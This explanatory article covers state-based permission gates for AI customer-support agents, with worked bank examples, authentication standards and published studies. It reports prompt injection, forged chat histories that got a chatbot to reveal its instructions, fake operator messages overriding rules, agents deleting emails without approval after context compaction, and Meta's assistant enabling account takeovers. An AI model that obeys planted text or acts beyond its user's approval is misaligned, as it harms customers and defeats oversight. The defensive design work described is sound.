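# How an AI agent's permissions change as a user is verified and a workflow advances

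## Why the same request can be allowed at one moment and refused at another

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can act through software functions as well as write text. Companies use agents to answer customers and staff, and to carry out requests such as refunds, password resets and changes of address. Whether the agent should carry out a request often depends on facts that change during the conversation, chiefly who has proved their identity and which steps of the work are complete. Designers can make an agent's permissions change with those facts. Ordinary software then keeps the facts in a record outside the model, checks the record whenever the model requests an action, and updates it when they change. Security researchers had worked out most of this idea for office paperwork by 1997.

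### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer describes each function, or tool, that the model may request, including the tool's name and the arguments it takes. A tool call is model output in a fixed format that names one of these tools and fills in the arguments. The program around the model, called the runtime, runs the tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

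The runtime sends the model the conversation so far and the list of tools. The model returns either a reply for the user or a tool call, such as a request to run `change_phone` with an account number and a new phone number. If it returns a tool call, the runtime runs the function with those arguments, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without calling a tool. The model reads the tool's description and its result but has no access to the code that runs in between, so the runtime can put a check there. If the check fails, the runtime doesn't run the function and sends the model a refusal as the tool's result.

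On each turn, the model reads from its context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text a model can reference when generating a response, including the response itself. This text includes the developer's instructions, the customer's messages and tool results. Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that the order of tool calls emerges from the model's inference over this text. The developer doesn't fix that order in advance, and some of the text comes from untrusted people.

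That allows prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants text in material the model will read, such as an email or a CV, and the model treats the text as an instruction. The attack works because current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

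### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who somebody is. The digital identity *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as the process by which a claimant proves possession and control of one or more authenticators tied to an account, such as a password or an app on a registered phone. The glossary defines authorization as a decision to allow access, typically made by automatically evaluating the person's attributes. NIST also uses "authorization" for the resulting right. "Grant" is a handier word for a right that covers only a stated action, time or number of uses.

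When an agent works through stages, a customer may have proved her identity and still not be allowed to take the action she wants, because she has not yet confirmed the details or has already taken that action once today. This differs from many websites, where proving identity and getting permission look like the same step because a successful login gives access to everything at once.

### One request at five moments

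Suppose a bank customer writes "change the phone number on my account" to a support agent five times in one afternoon. The bank requires her to pass a strong identity check and to confirm the new number after the agent reads it back, and it allows only one change per session. The bank is strict because whoever holds the registered number may receive the bank's security codes.

The runtime keeps a state record with five fields. The table gives their values at the moment each request arrives.

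| Moment | Account | Verification level | Number confirmed | Changes made | Session | Runtime's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | unknown | none | none | 0 | open | Refuse; offer verification |
| Weakly verified | 2071 | weak | none | 0 | open | Refuse; request a stronger check |
| Strongly verified, details read back | 2071 | strong | ending 0142 | 0 | open | Allow |
| Just after the change | 2071 | strong | none | 1 | open | Refuse a second change |
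| After the session expires | unknown | none | none | 1 | expired | Refuse |

At the start, the customer could be anyone. Giving a date of birth and a postcode moves her to the weak level. A relative could have supplied both, so the bank might tell her its opening hours but will not redirect her security codes. She then approves a prompt in the bank's app, the agent reads the new number back, she says yes, and the call to change the number goes through.

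Just after the change, the agent refuses a second one because the customer has used her one allowed change, even though she is as well verified as she was a minute earlier. If she now notices that she confirmed a wrong digit, she has to go to a human. A bank that writes this rule has accepted that it will annoy some customers.

When the session expires, the customer's status in the record returns to "unknown", but the chat still contains the successful check and the agent's confirmation. A model that relied only on the chat could easily treat the person typing as the verified customer, who may have walked away from a shared computer. The runtime uses the record to decide whether to allow a request.

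Changes to contact details pose a real security risk. In May 2026, Meta's AI support assistant replaced the email address on Instagram accounts for people who did not own them, without sending a confirmation to the address already on file. *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* (The Decoder) describes the incident, and *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports its scale.

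### A decision and an update

Two small functions produce every row of the table. One decides and the other keeps the record current.

```
allow(state, request) is true when
    state.session          = open
    state.account          = request.account
    state.level            = strong
    state.confirmed_number = request.new_number
    state.changes_made     = 0

next_state(state, event)
    customer passes weak check    ->  account = 2071, level = weak
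    customer passes strong check  ->  level = strong
    customer confirms a number    ->  confirmed_number = that number
    runtime dispatches the change ->  changes_made = 1, confirmed_number = none
    session times out             ->  session = expired, account = unknown,
                                      level = none, confirmed_number = none
```

The function `allow` reads the record and changes nothing. The runtime calls it at a gate, a point that every `change_phone` call must pass, and all five conditions must hold. The function `next_state` takes the record and an event and returns the new record. This change is called a transition. Much of the security depends on what counts as an event and who can report one. If the model could trigger the event "customer passes strong check" by writing that sentence, the gate would provide no protection.

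The confirmation has to match the number in the request, because a plain yes/no field would allow a request for a different number once the customer had agreed to the first. This version stores the counter in the session, so each new session starts from zero. A bank that wants a once-a-day limit must store the count with the account.

Published systems have the same two parts under other names. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a runtime that checks every proposed tool call against a formal policy. Its decision function takes three inputs: the proposed call, evidence drawn from the live backend, and a history of earlier events. The answer is "allow" only under the following condition:

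allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (every check ran without error)

A permit marks the action as a type that the agent may perform at all. In the bank's case, the permit would be "support agents may change phone numbers", and the strong check and the confirmation would be requirements. The last term covers missing data. If the runtime cannot read the verification level because a database is down, the call fails, and no rule can allow it, however the rule is written. Sankar and colleagues prove that their evaluator matches the formal meaning of the policy. They note that the proof helps only if the backend evidence is accurate and every consequential call passes through the monitor.

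Their runtime keeps a journal of events, while the bank example keeps five fields. The two approaches are similar because the fields summarize the trace (the ordered list of tool calls, arguments and results so far) and can be computed from it. A journal takes more storage, but it lets a designer later add a rule about an event that no field recorded.

The runtime has to update its record of a one-time action before the action runs. If the connection drops after the runtime sends the change to the bank's systems, the model gets no result and may well try again. Sankar and colleagues have the runtime enter a reservation in the journal before the tool runs, so that nobody can repeat a single-use operation while its outcome is unknown. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) takes the same approach with an agent that may send a report only to Alice, and only once. Its enforcement program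 subtracts the permission from the stored task state before calling the mail tool, and refuses a second send even if the first one failed. This is the safe choice, but if the mail server fails after the permission is subtracted, Alice does not get her report and the agent is not allowed to try again.

### What a fixed role or tool list leaves out

Organisations usually assign permissions by role. *Role-Based Access Control* (Sandhu, 1997) describes the basic concept, in which an organisation attaches permissions to roles and people acquire those permissions by becoming members of the roles. For agents, the nearest equivalent is an allowlist of tools. The support agent may call `change_phone` and `look_up_balance` but not `close_account`.

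A request made just before a customer's phone number changes and one made just after come from the same customer in the same role, and can use the same tool and arguments. A rule based only on those facts gives the same result both times. A fixed role or allowlist therefore lets the bank allow the change always or never, but not only once. It also can't make the change wait until the number has been read back to the customer, because reading it back alters neither her role nor the list of tools.

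Muruaga gives a worse example, in which an agent may read confidential documents and send external email. Each permission is reasonable and the agent needs both, but together they let it email the documents to an outsider without breaking any single rule. To prevent this, the system has to check whether the agent has read confidential documents before allowing it to send the email.

Roles and tool lists can express these permissions, as long as they aren't held fixed for the whole conversation. The bank could create a role for "strongly verified customers who have confirmed a number and not yet used their change" and move people in and out of it. It could also add `change_phone` to the tool list at the right moment and remove it afterwards. Either way, some software must move the customer or edit the list whenever the relevant event occurs, and that software does the same job as `next_state`.

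Such rules seem to be common where people have looked. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined the instruction files that developers leave for their AI agents in public code repositories, keeping only projects created or actively maintained in 2026. It found constraints on order in 90% of these projects, such as a ban on committing code before running the tests. Over 40% had nested or conditional rules, such as allowing internet access only for queries to an official interface. These are coding projects, so the percentages are weak evidence about banks. Zhang and colleagues also counted sentences in a file that the model reads, although they write that the projects "enforce" the constraints.

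A rule that exists only in the prompt is just more text in the context window. The model may misinterpret it, fail to apply it, or follow later text instead. In tests by Sankar and colleagues, agents with no gate executed calls that their policy forbade.

### Task-based authorization, 1997

Thomas and Sandhu (1997), in *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)*, started from paper forms. When a clerk signs a sales order, the signature authorises certain further actions for a limited time, and the organisation expects those actions to stop once it lapses. Computer access control at the time, which Thomas and Sandhu called passive, had no equivalent. It checked whether a subject held a permission for an object and, if so, granted access any number of times. It kept no record of past accesses or use, and it could not suspend a permission without revoking it.

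In the passive view, a permission is an element of S × O × A, a combination of a subject, an object and an action. "Task-based Authorization Controls" adds two components, making a permission an element of S × O × A × U × AS. U holds usage and validity counts. AS is the authorization step, the paper's computer equivalent of one signature, which ties the permission to a particular task in progress.

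Each step is dormant until a task invokes it. If the processing succeeds, the step becomes valid and its permissions turn on. Each use reduces the number remaining, and at the last use, or if the step is revoked, it becomes invalid and its permissions turn off. A valid step can also go on hold, with its permissions inactive until somebody reinstates it. The phone number change fits this pattern fairly well. It is dormant while the customer is anonymous, invoked while she goes through the checks, valid once she has confirmed the number, and invalid as soon as the runtime dispatches it. A fraud alert during the conversation could put the change on hold.

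They wanted to automate all this because administrators turn permissions on too early or too late and often leave them on long after the work is finished, and because nobody can track every running workflow by hand. They offered a conceptual framework and had only begun to build a prototype. Their setting was also easier in one respect, since a workflow program of 1997 followed application logic that somebody had written down. A language model picks its next call based on whatever text it has just read, so the gate has to handle calls in any order, including orders that no designer thought of.

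Agent researchers have been slow to return to the subject. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, treats the record of what an agent may do as a separate category, "policy and permission state", and ranks it among the least studied kinds of state. Authority comes up in 72 of the 435 works the survey covers.

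## What the state record holds and who may change it

Five fields are enough for the bank example, where one customer changes only a phone number. A record that also handles wrong guesses, interrupted requests and several kinds of action needs about eight. The table gives their values at 14:06, just before the change goes through.

| Field | Value at 14:06 | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
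| Verified customer identifier | 2071 | A verified customer names someone else's account and the agent changes it |
| Verification level | strong | A date of birth and a postcode open the same actions as an approval in the bank's app |
| Stage | number confirmed | The change runs before the customer has heard the number read back |
| Failed attempts | 1 | A stranger keeps guessing until a guess is right |
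| Pending action | change phone to number ending 0142 | The customer agrees to one number and the model sends another |
| Grants | `change_phone`, one use | One permission covers any number of changes |
| Expiry | 14:12 | Whoever sits down at the computer next inherits her status |
| Version number | 8 | Code acts on an old copy of the record |

The version number goes up by one with every write, so code that read the record earlier can tell that its copy is old.

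The customer identifier can also determine which customer a tool acts for. Salesforce demonstrates this in a sample booking app for Agentforce, its product for building agents. One action verifies the user and returns a customer ID, a variable holds the ID, and the platform passes it to the later booking action. The bank can do the same by filling in account 2071 itself whenever the model requests `change_phone`. A customer who asks to change her neighbour's phone number then can't alter the neighbour's account, because the tool takes no account number from the model.

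A gate can only check what the record contains. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026), which describes a way to recheck permission at the moment an action takes effect, acknowledges that its mechanism cannot enforce a condition on facts it does not observe. If the bank's record has no field for fraud alerts, no gate will stop a change because of one. But each extra field needs code to keep it accurate.

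### One update, step by step

Take the field that matters most here, the verification level, at 14:02. The customer has just tapped "approve" in the bank's app, and the model requests a tool called `check_approval`. The runtime adds the session and account numbers from its own record and asks the bank's identity service for the outcome. Then it runs something like this:

```
accept the result only if
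    every expected field is present and has the right type
    result.session = this session
    result.account = state.account
    result.time    is within the last two minutes

if accepted and result.outcome = approved
    state.level   = strong
    state.expiry  = now + 10 minutes
    state.version = state.version + 1

if accepted and result.outcome = denied
    state.failed_attempts = state.failed_attempts + 1
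    state.version         = state.version + 1

if not accepted
    change nothing

send to the model: one sentence stating the outcome
```

The session check prevents an approval given in one chat from raising the level in another, and the time check rules out old approvals. A denial is a valid result and has to count against the customer, but a garbled reply gives the runtime no information about her.

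The model receives only a sentence such as "Identity confirmed; read the new number back." It doesn't need the rest of the service's reply, which might include details such as the name of the customer's phone, and it could repeat them to whoever is typing. The sentence is only a copy of what the state record holds, so the `level` field doesn't change if the model forgets the sentence or reads a forged one with the same words.

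Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, give this procedure a formal shape. Their record is a set of triples (k, v, σ), each holding a key, its value and its type. Every tool t has a contract {P} t {Q}, a notation from Hoare logic, which is a system for reasoning about whether programs are correct. The condition P must hold in the current state S before the tool runs. The condition Q must hold for the result r before the runtime stores it:

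```
next S = Update(S, r)   if S and r satisfy Q, and r is well formed
next S = S              otherwise
```

ToolGate discards a rejected result, so it reaches neither the record nor the model. It sends an accepted result to the model unchanged, whereas the bank would send its one sentence.

When a lookup fails, the runtime should leave the record unchanged. If it also left the record unchanged after a one-time action, the agent could attempt that action again. The runtime therefore needs to enter a reservation before a one-time action runs, as in Sankar and colleagues' approach.

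Liu and colleagues measured how many tasks an agent finished. With GPT-5.2, ToolGate passed 85.5% to 93.0% of tasks across the three groups in the ToolBench benchmark, compared with 82.8% to 90.5% for the best competing method. This is decent evidence that the checks don't interfere with ordinary work, but weak evidence about whether they stop attackers.

### Who may write to it

A value can enter the record from four sources, which deserve very different levels of trust. The bank's own systems deserve the most, because they hold the accounts and nothing in the agent can correct their errors. Runtime code comes next. It is reliable for things it does itself, such as counting attempts, reading the clock and dispatching a call, but it has to query a backend for anything else.

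Values that the model extracts from the conversation rank well below both. The new phone number has to come from the conversation, and the runtime can safely store it as a pending action because storing it grants no permissions until the customer confirms it. If the model extracts an order number, code can check whether the order belongs to account 2071 before using it.

Text sent by the user's browser ranks last, because whoever controls the browser can alter everything it sends, even if the page shows only a chat box. Values extracted by the model rank just above it. The gap is smaller than it looks, since the model extracts those values from the same untrusted text and adds mistakes of its own. They still rank higher because an attacker has to manipulate the model to change them, but can rewrite the browser's text directly.

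*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* treats durable stored state as trusted, and both the model and content returned by tools as untrusted. This is sensible, because a tool that reads an email returns a stranger's words through the same channel that carries the identity service's approval. The runtime should therefore trust only particular fields from particular services and never let free text set a permission, whichever tool returned it.

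Suppose a developer adds a `verified` field and a tool called `set_verified`, and writes in the prompt that the agent should call the tool once the customer has answered the security questions. The gate always reads the field correctly, but the field becomes true whenever the model calls `set_verified`, and only a sentence in the prompt governs when it does so. Text that could have caused the model to change the phone number can cause it to call `set_verified` first. The developer has only moved the prompt rule and may have made matters worse, because one wrong call now opens every gate that reads the field, and the log shows a properly verified customer.

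Salesforce says developers must make sure that the model cannot change a value that controls which actions are available. In its sample app, the output of an action called Verify Customer sets `IsCustomerVerified`, and a filter blocks booking and three other actions until that value is true. The app also has a prompt rule telling the model when to regard a customer as verified, but this is harmless because it only helps the agent hold a sensible conversation. The protection depends on how well Verify Customer checks the customer's identity.

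### When the browser supplies the history

The model needs the conversation so far on every turn, so some program has to store it between turns. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 chatbot plugins that website owners can install. Those using ordinary web requests stored the history on a server run by the website or the plugin's maker, with the model provider, or in the visitor's browser. Eight plugins, used by about 8,000 websites, kept it in the browser and did not check that it came back unaltered. Forged histories made the chatbots three to eight times as likely to do something unintended, such as writing computer code for a visitor to a shop's website.

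Those plugins mostly serve small organisations, and Kaya and colleagues left out enterprise products because they consider them generally less prone to such flaws. But Eurostar, the cross-Channel train operator, made much the same mistake. Willing (2025), in *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*, reports on a test by the British firm Pen Test Partners. The visitor's browser sent the whole conversation with each request. The server cryptographically signed messages that passed its content check, but it verified only the latest message's signature. A visitor could therefore alter earlier messages, and the model would treat them as trusted history. Ross Donald, who ran the test, got the chatbot to disclose its instructions and the name of its model, and to return web code that ran in his own chat window. The server also accepted made-up conversation and message identifiers.

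City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* includes Eurostar's reply that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that no sensitive customer data was at risk. Nothing in the published findings contradicts this. Donald did not reach anyone else's data or show harm to another customer, and he said the risk would be greater if the chatbot could access personal data.

The incident was minor because a visitor who forges a help chatbot's history mostly changes the text that he himself will read. The same flaw would be serious in the bank's agent if the agent looked for "identity confirmed" in the conversation, since customers could write their own confirmation.

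The standard web engineering remedy is for the server either to keep the history and accept only the new message from the browser, or to sign the whole history together with the conversation's identifier and verify all of it on every turn. Signing doesn't stop a visitor from sending back a genuine copy saved before she used her one change, because its signature will still be valid. The server has to keep the count of changes with either method.

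Nobody can yet say which defence for conversation histories works best. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) found no published study that tests different defences against the same attacks and reports what each catches, how often it raises false alarms and how much it slows the system down.

### Can the model keep track by itself?

A separate record has drawbacks. Someone has to choose the fields and write the update code, and the record reflects only the events they anticipated. If the customer says "hang on, my daughter has that phone now", a competent model will understand that the earlier confirmation of the number no longer holds, but the number stays confirmed in the record until some code clears it. A model that could reliably keep such facts in its context window would save a lot of this work.

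Long conversations make that harder. When the text approaches the limit of the context window, most agent software uses context compaction, in which a model summarises the text and the summary replaces the original in the context. Summer Yue told an agent to suggest which emails to delete but to take no action until she said so. In a post that Willison reproduced on his blog, she wrote that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction and acted without her approval.

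*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this in 100 sessions. The agent never deleted emails without approval before compaction, but it did in 30 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction to get approval. When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still broke it in 13 sessions, so having the instruction in context did not guarantee compliance. Across a larger set of tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Storing the instructions separately from the summary and adding them back after compaction raised this to over 90%.

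A model may break a rule because of the summary it works from. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a company rule and then a request that would break it. None of them broke the rule while it was in view, but they broke it in 30% of runs after an aggressive summary. The model GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from another model's.

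Information stored outside the context survives compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran recent commercial models on long programming and research tasks. Forcing earlier and more frequent compaction barely changed the scores of the two models with million-token context windows that they could compare properly. They attribute this to the agent's work being in files that it can read again. Rules that existed only in the conversation were often lost. In one task set with three rules against cheating, on average about one was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth.

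They also tried saving the entire history to a file and telling the agent where to find it. That did not raise scores, and one model's score on a research benchmark fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The agent had to decide to open the file. In the bank's design, the runtime reads the record before every change, regardless of what the model does.

All three studies measured lost instructions, while a state record mostly holds facts. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to facts by treating a summary as a message that one party must write before learning what the other will ask. It proves that the shortest summary able to answer a set of questions within a given error rate is as long as the shortest such message. Mathematicians call this length one-way communication complexity. For some sets of questions, therefore, no summariser can stay within the error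 rate if the summary is shorter than a certain length.

In one test, Anthropic's compaction service was given 15,000 items and told that later questions would only be about whether a given item was in the set. Its error rate was close to that of random guessing, and far worse than that of a simple data structure of the same size. But the bank's record has only eight short fields, which easily fit into any summary. If a summary loses "level = strong", the summariser has chosen the wrong details to keep, and a better one could avoid the mistake.

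*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) makes the best case for trusting the model to track state. Pai and Xian had gpt-oss-120b, a fairly small open model, compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint. Tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four exact 32-bit numbers from one tool call to the next through 196 calls, and a single error would make the answer wrong. A model that got 99% of such steps right would finish correctly only about 14% of the time. On one hosting service, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct, or 62%. The model usually failed within the first 12 to 24 steps unless its own earlier reasoning was kept in its context on every turn.

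That is impressive for a task that allows no errors, and a bank conversation requires far less. The 62% excludes 71 runs on the same service that never produced an answer, some of them abandoned development runs. Counting them all would lower the rate to 20%. Ordinary code carries four numbers through 196 steps without error, and Pai and Xian themselves propose, as a next step, giving the model a tool to write values to durable storage and read them back.

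As models improve, reliability may well stop being a good argument for the external record. Better memory won't protect against forgery, because a model with perfect memory will also remember a forged "identity confirmed". The MD5 test didn't measure this risk, since nobody was trying to deceive the model.

Chen has the most direct evidence on this. In the main tests, restoring the company rules to the context word for word after each summary reduced violations to zero. Violations rose to 17% when a message in the conversation posed as an official update from the operator. Labelling the real rules as the operator's and stating that no message could override them only reduced this to 10%. Chen concludes that the operator's authority must come through a channel outside the text the model reads, because anyone who can add to that text can imitate the operator. This is a strong case for keeping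 a separate record of who is verified and what they may do, even if models never forget anything. The context window is probably good enough for softer details, such as the customer's tone or a preference she mentioned.

### Turn, session and customer

An accurate field can still fail if the record keeps it for the wrong length of time. Some facts apply to a single turn, such as a "yes" to the question the agent has just asked. Others apply to the whole session, or to the customer across all her sessions.

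Salesforce's *Enforce Business Rules with Variables and Action Filters*, a training unit for Agentforce, describes a resort's agent that gives loyal customers a credit of $250 or $500. The agent can issue the credit only if the customer's lifetime value is at least $25,000 and a variable called `isCreditIssued` is false. Once the agent issues a credit, the platform sets the variable to true, so the customer can't get a second credit in that conversation, even if she argues for one.

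Like the bank's counter of changes, the variable resets in every new session, so a customer in the top tier could open another chat and collect another $500. Salesforce notes this and advises anyone building a real agent to look up whether the customer has already received a credit for the current stay. The rule applies to a stay, so the record of the credit has to last as long as the stay. The lifetime value condition doesn't have this problem, because lifetime value describes the customer and doesn't reset with each chat.

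The bank should also count failed verification attempts per account rather than per session. Otherwise, a stranger who runs out of guesses can open a new chat and start again. But a per-account limit lets a malicious person lock a customer out by deliberately guessing wrong, so the bank has to decide which risk is worse.

A scope can also be too wide. If the bank stored "level = strong" with the customer's account, anyone who opened a new chat and gave her account number would start with her level of verification.

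## How a conversation moves from anonymous to verified

The bank's customer reached the strong level by approving a prompt in its app. Suppose the next customer doesn't have the app. He opens a chat, says he holds account 3318, and asks the agent to post his new debit card to a different address. The bank can check his identity with a one-time code, a short random number that it sends to his phone and he types back.

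### The steps of a sound check

The runtime first stores 3318 as a claimed account, in a separate field that no gate reads, because so far the bank knows only that somebody typed those four digits.

The runtime then asks the bank's identity service to check that the customer holds the claimed account. The service texts a six-digit code to the phone number on file. The tool that starts the check has no argument for a phone number, so neither the customer nor the model can choose where the code goes. The model gets a sentence to pass on, such as "If that account exists, a code is on its way to the registered phone." It gets the same sentence when the account doesn't exist, because a different one would let strangers find out which account numbers are real.

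When the customer types the code, ordinary software compares it with the one the service sent:

```
start_check()
    account   = state.claimed_account
    challenge = random code for this session and this account,
                valid for 10 minutes
    send the code to the phone on file for the account

finish_check(answer)
    if challenge is missing, expired or used   ->  return "no match"
    if challenge.account is locked             ->  return "locked"
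    if answer is wrong
        failures[challenge.account] + 1        ->  return "no match"
    if answer is right
        mark the challenge as used
        state.account = challenge.account
        state.level   = the level this method earns

->  return "match"
```

The runtime takes the verified account from the challenge, not from the customer's latest claim. Otherwise, a customer who changed his claim while waiting for the code could be verified for an account for which no challenge had been issued.

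From then on, tools read the customer's identity from `state.account`, as in the phone number example. If he adds, "Do the same for my wife's card, she's on 3319," the runtime stores 3319 as a new claim, and his wife has to pass her own check.

It is better for the customer to type the code into a separate box than into the chat, because the code then never enters the context window or the chat log. A fraudster who poses as the bank's agent and asks for a code is also more likely to fool customers who are used to typing codes into chats.

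### What each kind of evidence proves

A code is one of several kinds of evidence a support agent might accept. A correct answer can prove quite different things depending on the kind of evidence.

| Evidence | What it proves | Who else could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Name and postcode | The person knows two facts about the customer | Relatives, neighbours, anyone who has seen an envelope |
| Account facts, such as the last bill | The person has seen a bill or a statement | Housemates, mail thieves, buyers of leaked data |
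| One-time code to a contact on file | The person can read messages sent to that contact now | Whoever holds the phone, or talks the customer into reading out the code |
| Existing login | Somebody logged in on this device earlier | Whoever is using the device now |
| Face video | The face on the video resembles the customer's | Somebody with a good enough fake |

More evidence of the same kind helps less than it seems to, because one leaked customer list may contain a name, a postcode and a date of birth. A thief usually has to get a code and a password in different ways, so they are a better pair.

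NIST's current digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4 (2025), define three levels of authentication. The first accepts a single factor, such as a password. The second requires two different factors, such as a password and a registered device. The third also requires a cryptographic key that nobody can copy off its device, and a method that resists phishing. A texted code doesn't resist phishing, because a customer can read it out to the wrong person.

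The guidelines don't accept personal knowledge questions as authentication at any level, so the bank's "weak" level falls below the lowest of NIST's three. They allow one-time login codes by text message, with restrictions, but not by email, partly because a stolen password may be enough to open the inbox. An organisation may still email a recovery code to an address it has already validated.

A face is not a secret, and NIST accepts a biometric match only together with a physical device that the customer has registered. That caution looks justified, since attackers reportedly used AI-generated video to get past an automated selfie check at Meta in 2026. The Decoder reported the attack, citing the security blog The CyberSec Guru.

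Even at the highest of these levels, the bank's check establishes only that the same person has come back. A man who opened account 3318 under a false name could pass it every time. NIST has a separate rating, for identity proofing, that covers whether the account holder is who he said he was when he opened the account.

### Stronger proof for riskier actions

The bank doesn't need strong proof of identity for every request. It might accept a date of birth and a postcode before posting a paper statement to the address on file, since a stranger who asks for one only causes the real customer to get an extra letter. Sending a card to a new address is far riskier, because a stranger could have it sent to themselves.

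Step-up authentication means asking for stronger proof only when an action calls for it. RFC 9470, a 2023 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, sets out how an online service and an app can do this:

1. The app sends a request with an access token, a piece of data that stands for the user's login.
2. The service finds that the login was too weak or too long ago for this request. It refuses with the error `insufficient_user_authentication` and names the strength it needs, the maximum age of the login, or both.
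3. The app sends the user to the login server, which runs the stronger check.
4. The login server issues a new token that records how and when the user logged in.
5. The app repeats the request with the new token, and the service checks it again.

A support agent can follow the same pattern. The gate refuses the request to redirect the card and returns the reason "level too low, strong required". The runtime starts the stronger check, and the model explains to the customer why a code is coming. Once the level rises, the runtime rechecks every condition in the gate, since the level was only one of them.

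If the customer is already logged in to the bank's website when he opens the chat, the runtime can copy his account and level from that login and skip the first check. If he logged in this morning and left the laptop open in a café, the standard's maximum age lets the runtime require a new login.

For a bank, asking for proof of identity when a request requires it seems better than demanding the strongest proof at the start of every chat, provided the agent mentions the coming check early. Demanding the strongest proof at the start turns away people with harmless questions and gives every session more permissions than most need. Some designers still prefer it because it leaves fewer paths to test, and because no customer explains his whole problem only to find that he can't pass the check.

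Step-up verification is only as strong as the easiest way to reach the higher level. Many services offer a link such as "I don't have my phone". If that link leads to two questions about the last bill, anyone who can answer them can reach the higher level.

### Who compares the answers

A language model can compare a customer's answers with his record itself, by looking up his date of birth and address and deciding whether they match what he said. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) uses this design in the authentication policy of its benchmark, where agents serve the customers of an imaginary bank. The bank's rules, including its identity verification workflows, are spread over 698 documents.

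The one advantage of this is that a model handles untidy answers well. It can recognize that Liz may be Elizabeth, and that "third of the fourth" may be a date in April or March, depending on where the customer lives.

But the customer's private data is in the context window before anyone knows who is asking. The model may reveal some of it while trying to help, for instance by saying that the postcode should end in 4QT. A caller with a sad story about a recent house move may also persuade the model to accept a wrong address. And if the model reports its decision through a tool, the design has the same flaw as the `set_verified` tool.

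High scores on this benchmark would be poor evidence on any of these points. Shi and colleagues grade a task by whether the bank's database ends up in the correct state, so an agent could read out a customer's birth date to a stranger and still pass. This is a reasonable way to measure whether agents can follow complicated rules, and no real customers are involved, but a company that used the same arrangement in a live service would put real customers at risk.

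Alternatively, a tool can compare the customer's answers with the record. The model passes on the answers, and the tool returns "match" or "no match" without revealing anything from the record. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents for an electricity company that work this way. Their tool also reports how many attempts remain, but never which detail was wrong.

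Guessing is much harder when the tool doesn't reveal which detail was wrong. Suppose a user must give two four-digit numbers. If the tool reports only whether both are correct, a guesser could need up to 100 million attempts (10,000 × 10,000). Reporting on each number separately reduces that to at most 10,000, because every attempt tests both numbers at once.

A tool accepts fewer imprecise answers than a model does, so its developers have to decide how much variation to allow. Meyer and colleagues match names by sound, which they describe as lenient. They also point out that a tool can withhold the record from the model but can't stop the model from making up a reason why verification failed.

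Weak evidence remains weak even when it is correctly matched to the customer's record. The electricity company asks for an account number, a full name and either the postcode or the amount of the last bill. Someone could easily get all of these from a single bill in a recycling bin.

### The Meta account takeovers

Account recovery is the hardest case for any of these designs. The user can't log in, so there is no login to copy an identity from, and an honest customer who has lost his phone looks much like a thief. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) describes the evidence the company used for recovery, including familiar devices, familiar locations and an optional selfie video.

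Meta (2026) released its AI support assistant widely in March 2026. It could reset passwords and update profile settings on Facebook, with Instagram to follow. Meta also began offering it to people who couldn't log in to either service, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

Within weeks, people were using it to take over other people's Instagram accounts. According to Meta's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach occurred on 17 April, was discovered on 31 May, and affected 20,225 people.

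Meta explained the failure in a letter quoted in Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026). A person asking for a password reset could supply an email address. The system should have rejected any address that didn't match the one on the account, but it sent reset links to those addresses too. Whoever received the link could choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication. The company's lawyer wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed "a bug in a separate code path".

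Press accounts disagree with the letter, and with each other, on several points:

- **What changed on the account.** The Decoder reported that the assistant replaced the email address on file. Meta's letter describes only a link sent to the wrong address. The account was lost either way, but the two versions point to different faulty functions.
- **Two-factor authentication.** The Decoder reported that attackers bypassed it entirely. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers to take* (2026), they could request resets on protected accounts but could not take those accounts over. Engadget's version agrees with Meta's letter and is probably right.
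- **Start and end.** The CyberSec Guru found talk of the method in Telegram channels from late March, weeks before Meta's date. The Decoder also has Meta disabling the faulty functions on the evening of 29 May, two days before the company says it discovered the flaw.
- **Scale.** The Star's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026) gives figures from internal Meta documents seen by The New York Times. They put the number of affected accounts at about 34,000, of which 20,000 were breached, and more than 3,500 had their usernames changed. The smaller figure is close to Meta's filing, so the two totals probably count different things.

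Hijackers posted pro-Iran messages from a Space Force official's account, and some victims told the news site 404 Media that they couldn't reach a human at Meta for help.

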